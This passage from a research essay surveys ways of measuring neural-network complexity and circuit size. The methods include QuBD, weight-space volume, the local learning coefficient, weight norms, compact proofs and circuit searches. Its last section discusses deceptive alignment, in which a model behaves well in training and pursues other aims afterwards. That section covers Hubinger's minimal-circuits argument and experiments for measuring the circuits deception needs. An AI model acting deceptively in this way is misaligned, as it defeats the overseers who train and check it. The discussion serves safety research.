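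#### Extending it to ordinary weights

Researchers had previously applied BDM to ordinary networks by keeping only the sign of each weight. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that this measures something other than the original network, since many different networks have the same signs. Their method, QuBD, usually rounds each weight to an 8-bit number. It then makes one grid from the first bit of every weight, another from the second bit, and so on. The network's score is the sum of the grids' BDM scores.

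They report the score as a percentage of the score for random weights. It fell as image classifiers learned, rose when one of them began to overfit, and fell in a grokking experiment once the network could answer new examples. In 100 public image models, the first bits of the weights had clearly lower scores than random bits, while the last bits looked random. This matched a test on five models, in which accuracy fell little as long as each weight kept its first four to six bits.

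The changes can be small. In one comparison, a trained network scored 95.5% of what random weights would. Like BDM, QuBD loses sensitivity in large networks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues derive a formula by which a random grid for one million weights contains about 61% of all possible blocks, and one for five million contains about 99%. Once nearly all blocks are present, the score can grow only through the logarithms of their counts. Treating the grids as independent adds a different error, because it counts their shared structure more than once.

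### Weight-space volume

Another approach uses the probability p that randomly chosen weights would give an equivalent network. The complexity is then −log₂ p bits. A network that behaves the same after large changes to its weights has a high p, so it is simple by this measure.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, draw the weights from the distribution used to initialise the network before training. They count another network as equivalent if its outputs have an average KL divergence from the original's below some threshold, such as 0.01. They also consider only networks that we can reach from the original in a straight line without crossing the threshold. If r(u) is the distance to the edge of this region in direction u, and there are n weights, then with a uniform distribution

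volume = constant × the average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u.

Dividing by the total volume gives p. For the usual bell-shaped distribution, each point also gets a weight according to its probability.

The power of n makes the average very hard to estimate. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the region extends twice as far in one in every million directions as in the others. Each of these rare directions contributes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as an ordinary one, so together they account for almost all of the volume. A sample of 1,000 directions would almost certainly miss them and overstate the complexity by about 980 bits.

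Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the loss seems flat, then correcting for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions using records that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. The estimate of the volume is right on average whatever directions they favour, so the chance that it is more than 1,024 times the true volume is below 1 in 1,024. The estimated complexity may therefore be far too high but is very unlikely to be more than ten bits too low, so in practice it works as an upper bound.

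For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate of p is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That comes to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight. Writing out the weights at 16 bits each would take less than half as many bits, so the estimate gives a poor upper bound on description length. The sampling may have missed most of the volume, or training may have moved the weights to values that are rare at initialisation.

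The measure is more useful for comparisons. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which had overfitted their training data had smaller volumes, and so higher complexity, than ones that generalised well. They also found that the complexity of a Pythia language model rises during training. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied QuBD to a larger Pythia model, Pythia-1B, its score fell during training. These results are compatible because the two measures capture different properties. QuBD gives random weights a high score because they have no pattern. An untrained network is simple by volume because a great many other settings of its weights would produce the same uninteresting behaviour. Circuit size is closer to the volume measure, since it also concerns what the network does.

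### The local learning coefficient

Volume depends on the threshold for counting two networks as equivalent. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how quickly the volume shrinks as we tighten the threshold. Lau and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). They based it on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

For a network with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, V(c) is the area of the region where the loss is at most c. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

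| Loss | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| a² | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.224 | ½ |

With the first loss, both weights have to be close to zero, and the LLC is half the number of weights, its usual value when every direction matters. With the second, b has no effect, so the network behaves as if it had one weight. With a²b², either weight can take any value as long as the other is close to zero. The network again counts as having one effective weight, although each weight affects the loss when the other is not zero.

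The LLC, λ, is also the number of bits that halving the permitted loss adds to the complexity −log₂ V, because doing so multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). But the definition applies only as c approaches zero, so between the two values of c in the table, the area for a²b² shrinks as if λ were about 0.39.

#### The sampling estimate

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a real network. Researchers instead start at the trained weights and take many small steps, each combining a move downhill, some random noise and a pull back towards the start. They then estimate

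λ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples. If there are many flat directions, the weights can wander without raising the loss, so the estimate is low. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.05, the LLC would be about 54.

The result is an estimate, and it can be negative if the steps reach a lower loss than training did. Lau and colleagues tested it on networks without nonlinear functions, whose true LLC is known from theory. They used only the last 10% of each run, and in some runs the weights still kept moving away until the calculation failed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also had to tune the sampling to keep it stable. Its step sizes differ by a factor of six between experiments, and its numbers of steps by a factor of five.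 Comparing two estimates is risky unless the settings are the same and small changes to them don't matter.

#### Modular addition

Modular addition is a good test because we know roughly how the complexity should grow. A table of all sums modulo a prime p has p² entries, but a network that has learned the rule mainly needs a useful representation of each of the p numbers. In 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the LLC for different values of p. It grew roughly in proportion to p for networks that had learned addition and to p² for networks trained on a random table of answers.

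These results suggest that the LLC can distinguish a rule from memorisation when the networks have the same design. But in one experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, an MLP had a lower LLC than the network that generalised. The paper's explanation is that the MLP's loss had an unusually large number of singularities, where weights can trade off against each other as a and b do in the last row of the table. So a low LLC alone doesn't show that a network has learned a rule.

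The ordinary LLC measures the complexity of the whole network. Researchers can estimate an LLC for one attention head by varying only that head's weights, though the result still depends on the rest of the network.

### Weight norm

The weight norm measures how large a network's weights are, for example by summing their squares. It is very easy to calculate, and training usually includes some pressure to keep it small. DeMoss and colleagues point out that it can be misleading, because a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1.

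Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, avoids this objection by asking for the smallest norm with which any network of a given kind can compute a function f. For any power q of at least 1, the theorem is that

(smallest possible sum of |w|^q) / δ^q ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where w runs over the weights, δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take, and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

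The theorem requires every weight to be a multiple of δ and below some fixed maximum. The network must be a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and gains one position of working memory each time, so it can carry out any program. The function must give an answer for every input, and the minimum is taken over networks of all sizes.

The first half of the proof starts with a network with N nonzero weights. Each adds at least δ^q to the sum, so N is no larger than the left-hand side. We can describe the network by listing where these weights are, which takes about log₂ N bits each, plus a few bits for their values. So K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. The second half stores the shortest program for f in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large matrix. A small amount of extra circuitry reads the program and runs it.

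For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, but the construction in the proof would use about 375,000 for the stored pattern alone. The two numbers get closer only very slowly as programs get longer, so the formula isn't a practical way to convert norms into bits.

The first half of the proof shows that the norm of any looped network with these fixed-precision weights gives an upper bound on the complexity of its function. A lower bound would need the smallest possible norm, which can't be computed, because computing it would give a computable lower bound on K. The theorem doesn't cover GPT-2 Small, which isn't a looped network. According to Musat, 2025 work by Arthur Jacot relates the minimum norm of one kind of non-looped network to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the network's function. That circuit is close to what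 we have called the smallest equivalent circuit.

The theorem also doesn't imply that volume measures Kolmogorov complexity. Musat proves that as looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either networks with small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produces any output.

### The length of an explanation

A network's complexity can also be measured by the length of the argument needed to explain why it behaves as it does. One version of this measure uses proofs, and the other uses weaker arguments.

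#### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes nearly 17 million runs.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to attend more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number it attends to. One can check from the weights how much more attention the larger number in each pair gets, and how strongly the network copies each number. A worst-case argument then covers many lists at once. Checking all 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers takes far less computation than running the network on every list.

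Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. The length of a proof found this way is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of the same guarantee. Proof length describes how the whole network does the task, and measuring it does not require choosing an ablation.

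The main difficulty was small errors with no apparent structure. In the real network these probably mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. After a few steps, this allowance can become so large that the guarantee is useless. A network with a simple mechanism and a little noise may therefore need a long proof.

#### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants explanations that can treat such noise as random. In a 2024 article on formal verification and heuristic explanations, Jacob Hilton described its method for scoring them, called surprise accounting:

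total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

Both parts are in bits, so an event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p. As an invented example, suppose a logic circuit with ten inputs outputs 1 on all 1,024 input combinations. If we treat each output as a fair coin toss, the total surprise is 1,024 bits. But the circuit's last gate is an OR of two signals, u and v, and v is always the opposite of u. One of the two signals is therefore always 1, and so is the output.

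This explanation includes three coincidences. The gate that produces v reads from u, one of 50 possible places, which adds 5.6 bits. That gate reverses the signal instead of copying it, and the last gate is an OR instead of an AND; each of these adds one bit. No surprise remains after that, so the total is 7.6 bits.

Unlike a proof, which has to remove all the remaining surprise, a heuristic explanation can leave some and count it in the total. If a network is right 99% of the time and its errors look random, the explanation can leave the errors unexplained. The total for any explanation is an upper bound on the lowest possible total, and it concerns one chosen behaviour, as a circuit does. The hard part is deciding what to expect by default. In the example, the answer depends on treating the wiring as random, which is much harder to do with trained weights.

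### When the rankings differ from an edge count

These measures can disagree with an edge count about which of two mechanisms is simpler. They can also disagree with each other. The table shows which mechanism each measure would rank as simpler in three invented comparisons:

| Comparison | Edge count | Compressed size | Weight-space volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty identical heads, all needed, or five different ones | Five heads | Twenty heads | Five heads |
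| One MLP that stores 10,000 unrelated facts, or a rule that uses 60 edges | The MLP | The rule | The rule |
| Two heads that can each do the job, or one head | One head | One head | Two heads |

A compressor can store one of the twenty heads and an instruction to repeat it. The repetition doesn't lower a complexity measure based on volume, because all the weights are drawn independently and each head has to come out right separately. The smallest norm in Musat's theorem is more like compression, since a looped network can use the same weights many times.

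Edge counts are misleading in the second comparison because they don't measure what happens inside a node. An MLP can hold a lot of information and still have only a few important edges. Using neurons or sparse-autoencoder features as nodes would show more of what happens inside the MLP.

In the third comparison, the edge count includes both heads, although the smallest faithful circuit would include only one. Suppose the weights of each head have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of coming out right, and that a head that comes out wrong does no harm. A network with one head then needs 100 bits. With two heads, there are two chances to get a working head, so the network needs only 99 bits. Backup heads like those in the IOI circuit can therefore make a mechanism look larger when measured by the number of heads involved, but slightly simpler when measured by volume.

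## Comparing the size of two mechanisms

Even if an estimate is too rough to give a mechanism's size, it can still show which of two mechanisms is smaller. A method that overestimates both by 20% ranks them correctly, but one that overestimates them by different amounts may not. Circuit searches overestimate by very different amounts. In Khadka's experiments, EAP-IG needed fewer edges for the Python documentation task than for the simple syllogism (2,000 against more than 3,000), but ACDC needed more (502 against 108).

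### What would show that one mechanism is smaller

Suppose a search finds a faithful circuit with 300 edges for mechanism A and one with 500 edges for mechanism B. These sizes are only upper bounds, so they don't show which mechanism has the smaller minimum circuit. If someone proves that every faithful circuit for B has more than 300 edges, then A's smallest circuit must be smaller than B's, even without a lower bound for A.

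It would also be enough to know how badly the search can overestimate B. Let U_A and U_B be the sizes of the recovered circuits, and suppose the search never returns more than r times the smallest size for B. B's smallest faithful circuit then has at least U_B / r edges, so A's is smaller whenever

U_B / U_A > r.

In the example the ratio is 1.67, so the conclusion holds if r is below that. The error on A doesn't matter, because a better search could only make A's circuit smaller. Researchers who want to check a ranking should therefore focus on shrinking the circuit that looks larger.

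Nobody knows r for a search on a language model, but experimenters can make it more likely that the errors for the two models are similar. They can use the same search, prompts, ablation and metric for both models, and compare the circuits at several thresholds. The two models should also do the task equally well. Faithfulness measures how much of its own model's performance a circuit reproduces, so a circuit may need fewer components to reproduce 90% of the performance of a model that does the task poorly. Finally, the difference in circuit size should be clearly larger than the differences between repeated searches of one model.

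Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested whether rankings by circuit size stay the same when the search changes. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, using three starting points for the last stage of training. For each of three kinds of circuit, they ranked the three groups of models by the average share of nodes in their circuits. They repeated the search for one kind, and for the other two they compared merging each head's query and key nodes with keeping them separate. The ranking was the same each time. When they resampled the models, the least certain pair of groups changed places 23% of the time.

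However, for circuits with a limit on their loss, tightening that limit from 0.08 to 0.04 changed the ranking. All the searches use gradient descent to learn which components to keep, so they could share an error that repetition wouldn't reveal. A stable ranking also doesn't mean the searches found the same components. In one model, the top groups of connections from repeated searches had an overlap of about 0.8, but random selections of the same size would have had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

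The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits in GPT-2 Small for individual prompts that test subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the prompt's template, and the groups shared almost no edges. If one model uses two mechanisms where another uses one, a search over mixed templates may return a larger circuit for the first model, even if each of its mechanisms is smaller than the other model's. Comparing the models on one template at a time as well can help avoid this problem.

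### A standard model and an adversarially trained one

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, by Adam Elimadi, makes the most direct comparison of this kind. Elimadi tested whether a model with activations that are easier to interpret also has smaller circuits. He trained copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard copy learned to predict the next token. The others had adversarial training, in which the model learns to predict well even when an attack changes the numbers that represent the tokens, within a small radius, to make the prediction as bad as possible.

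Six adversarial copies differed in the radius of the attack and the weight it had in training. Four passed a test of whether they also resisted stronger attacks. For the main comparison, Elimadi used the most resistant of these four, which he calls robust. The attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard copy. Both copies answered more than 99% of IOI prompts correctly, so they were similarly competent.

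He then trained the same kind of sparse autoencoder on each model's activations. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On the IOI prompts, 1,196 of its features were active at the positions that matter, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution to the task, compared with 343 in the standard model. These differences held for all three autoencoders he trained on each model.

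If feature counts were a good guide to circuit size, the robust model would need fewer edges too. Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and recorded the first circuit to reach each level of faithfulness. He repeated the whole experiment with text from another collection, FineWeb, for the further training:

| Faithfulness reached | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
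|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model needs fewer edges at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90% and 95%. The other three adversarial copies that passed the test also need 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90%, and 2,000 at 95%. With FineWeb, however, the robust model needs fewer edges at 70%.

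#### How much the grid matters

Each size Elimadi tested was roughly double the one before, such as 512, 1,000 and 2,000 edges. If faithfulness rises steadily with size, the robust model reaches 95% somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 edges, and the standard model between 8,000 and 16,000. The standard model's circuit could then be anywhere from 4 to 16 times as large as the robust model's. At 85%, where the two models tied, the true sizes could differ by almost a factor of two in either direction.

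But faithfulness doesn't rise steadily:

| Edges | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model falls just short of 90% at 2,000 edges. Lowering the threshold to 88% would reduce the number of edges it needs from 4,000 to 2,000, and the gap from fourfold to twofold.

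The robust model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, then drops to 0.92 at 4,000. Wu and colleagues suggest judging each size by the worst result at that size or any larger one, because they had seen even sharper swings on single prompts. By that rule the robust model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95%, so its advantage there shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The eightfold figure depends on the unusually good result at 2,000 edges. At 90%, the rule doesn't change the comparison.

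#### How much the search matters

Elimadi ran each circuit search once, on one set of prompts, and didn't measure how much circuit size varies between standard models trained with different random seeds. The robust copies in the main experiment are all compared with the same standard model, so if that model has an unusually large circuit, every copy will look small. The FineWeb pair has its own standard model, which needed half as many edges at 95% as the one in the main experiment. The robust model still had the smaller circuit in that pair, so the evidence that robust models have smaller circuits is stronger than the evidence for how much smaller they are.

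EAP-IG itself is a larger source of doubt. On IOI in the original GPT-2 Small, it needed about 24 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to recover 85% of the logit difference. An error that large on the standard model could account for the entire gap. The errors would largely cancel if they were similar in both models, but there is reason to think they differ. EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients at blends of two inputs, and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to changes in those inputs. The estimates could therefore be more accurate in the robust model, so EAP-IG would recover a smaller circuit there even if the model's smallest faithful circuit were no smaller. Running ACDC or Edge Pruning on both models would test this.

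Elimadi also tried EAP-GP. It did worse than EAP-IG on both models, which he thinks could be due to an error in his implementation. It also reversed the order of the two models by area under the faithfulness curve. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG again found a smaller circuit in the robust model at 95% (2,000 edges against 8,000), but this model is clearly worse at the task, so Elimadi doesn't count the result as support.

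The study shows fairly convincingly that feature counts can't substitute for edge counts. Its evidence that adversarial training makes the IOI mechanism smaller is weaker, and covers one task, one kind of attack and one small architecture.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to get smaller circuits is to limit the connections a model can use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then lowered the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

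They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to find the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They mean-ablated all nodes outside the circuit. A node is a single neuron, one channel (a single number) inside an attention head, or one channel that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes.

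The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense (ordinary) model that was equally good at predicting code. The gap was similar at every target loss tested. Tuning the search separately for each model and task made it less likely that poor settings favoured one model.

Gao and colleagues' way of counting edges probably favours the sparse model. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that read from ten channels and write to ten others, which makes 30 nodes. In a dense model, nearly all the 200 possible weights between them are non-zero, so the circuit has about 200 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from two channels and writes to one, the circuit has the same number of nodes but only 30 edges. The dense circuit may not need all 200, but the search removes only nodes, so any unneeded edges between the remaining nodes are still counted. Gao and colleagues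 say it would be better to prune edges directly. Doing so might narrow the gap between the two models.

Some of the circuits are small enough to explain completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. This suggests that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to misjudge the nesting, and the full model did make that mistake. The test supports this circuit, although a later replication found circuits in similar models that don't reflect what those models do.

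Even in these cases, which were the easiest, each circuit took about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. The search therefore hadn't found the smallest circuits.

#### The cost in capability

If the total number of weights is fixed, reducing the number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

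Sparsity may also make individual parts easier to understand. An automated method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that matter most in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

Wu and colleagues tested whether sparsity shrinks circuits by making a model use one mechanism for every wording of a task. The models they tested, which came from Gao and colleagues, still used different circuits for different wordings. These circuits shared more edges in the sparser models, but on one of the two tasks tested, the overlap between circuits for different tasks grew about as much. The models may just be using the same few components for more purposes.

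A small circuit in a sparse model is also weak evidence that the mechanism in a dense model is small. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a trained model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, the circuits found after this training overlapped only partly with those found before it. The training had reorganised the computation, so the size of the new circuits isn't an upper bound on the size of the mechanism in the original model.

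#### Heads, channels and neurons

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and the IOI circuit has 26 heads, but these counts use different units, so they don't show that closing a string takes a smaller mechanism. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 query channels, 64 key channels and 64 value channels, so the 26 heads come to 4,992 nodes if each channel counts as a node. The string-closing circuit uses only a few channels of a single head.

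Even within one graph, the comparison can depend on whether we count nodes or edges. The median circuits in *Circuit Condensation* have similar numbers of nodes, 58 for induction and 62 for subject–verb agreement, but the agreement circuit has more than twice as many edges (234 versus 98).

### Small circuits and deception

Comparisons of size also matter to an argument about AI safety. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it to be selected, then pursues other aims afterwards. Such a model needs extra computation to detect whether it is still in training, which an honest model doesn't need. If training strongly favoured small circuits, it might remove this computation and leave an honest model.

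Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a preference for short programs could lead to deception. A short program can carry out a very long search for ways to achieve some simple goal, and most simple goals aren't the ones its designers intended. The number of gates in a circuit limits how much computation it can do, so a preference for small circuits seemed more promising, though Christiano left open whether it would work.

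Evan Hubinger argued in a 2019 essay, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that it might not:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them is one that learns. Given some labelled images, for example, it searches for a rule that fits them and then applies the rule to a new image.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. This could happen because a circuit stays small by searching cheaply, and the policy that is easiest to find need not be the one with the smallest circuit.
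3. Combine the tasks into a single task that starts by choosing one of them at random. A circuit does well on the combined task exactly when it does well on average across the set, so the smallest circuit is the same.
4. The smallest circuit for the combined task therefore behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The circuit as a whole searches for as good a policy as it can find, so it isn't deceptive. But the pressure to be small acts on the search circuit, not on the policies it finds.

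One commenter pointed out that the proof would work for any property in place of deception, and never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It proves only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The argument therefore depends on the first two steps, which Hubinger makes plausible but doesn't prove.

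Another reader doubted the first step, arguing that people train models because they don't know how to write the right policy themselves, but the smallest circuit could have that policy built in. Hubinger replied that building in policies takes more gates as the number of tasks grows. Suppose storing a policy takes 1,000 gates per task and a learning procedure takes ten million gates in total. With more than 10,000 tasks, the circuit that learns is smaller. The reader agreed that a simple lookup table would eventually be larger, but expected a combination of good built-in rules to be smaller than a general search. Nobody has shown which of them is right for realistic tasks.

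Hubinger also once thought that a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive alignment. By 2024 he had concluded that it doesn't, and he expected experiments to do more than theory to settle how likely deception is.

#### Does training prefer small circuits?

A more basic objection is that training adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture, so it doesn't choose between circuits of different sizes. Because the architecture does the same amount of computation whatever it has learned, a model saves no time by leaving out a check for whether it is in training. Critics conclude that theories about a preference for short programs or small circuits don't apply to neural networks. Hubinger answers that these theories can easily be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size, but the critics don't see how.

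I think the objection is right that training doesn't directly reward small circuits. It could still favor them indirectly, because mechanisms share a limited set of weights, and a component that one mechanism doesn't use is available to another. We would have to measure how strong this effect is. One result from Gao and colleagues suggests that it may be weak. When they trained their sparse models on more text, the models predicted code better, but the circuits found by pruning generally got larger.

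#### What measuring size could add

Researchers could train two copies of a model, one of which behaves differently when the prompt contains a sign that training is over, and compare their circuits. An upper bound on the number of extra edges that deception needs would be useful. Suppose that adding 20 edges to an honest circuit of 1,000 edges makes it deceptive. If the same addition works on the smallest honest circuit, deception needs at most 20 more edges than honesty in that network, and a preference for small circuits would do little to favor honesty. A large measured difference would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed a smaller deceptive circuit.

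This experiment wouldn't show whether training favours the smaller mechanism. To test that, researchers would need to train many models that could end up with either mechanism and count how often each appears. A deceptive mechanism that researchers put into a model on purpose may also differ in size from one that arises by itself. In Hubinger's example, the same edges carry out the search whether it finds an honest policy or a deceptive one, so counting edges wouldn't tell the two apart.

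The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. A deceptive model and an honest one behave alike on the training prompts, so a search that uses only those prompts may leave out everything that makes the deceptive model different. The two circuits could then be the same size. To count the extra components, researchers need prompts on which the model deceives, and they may not have any unless they built the deception themselves.
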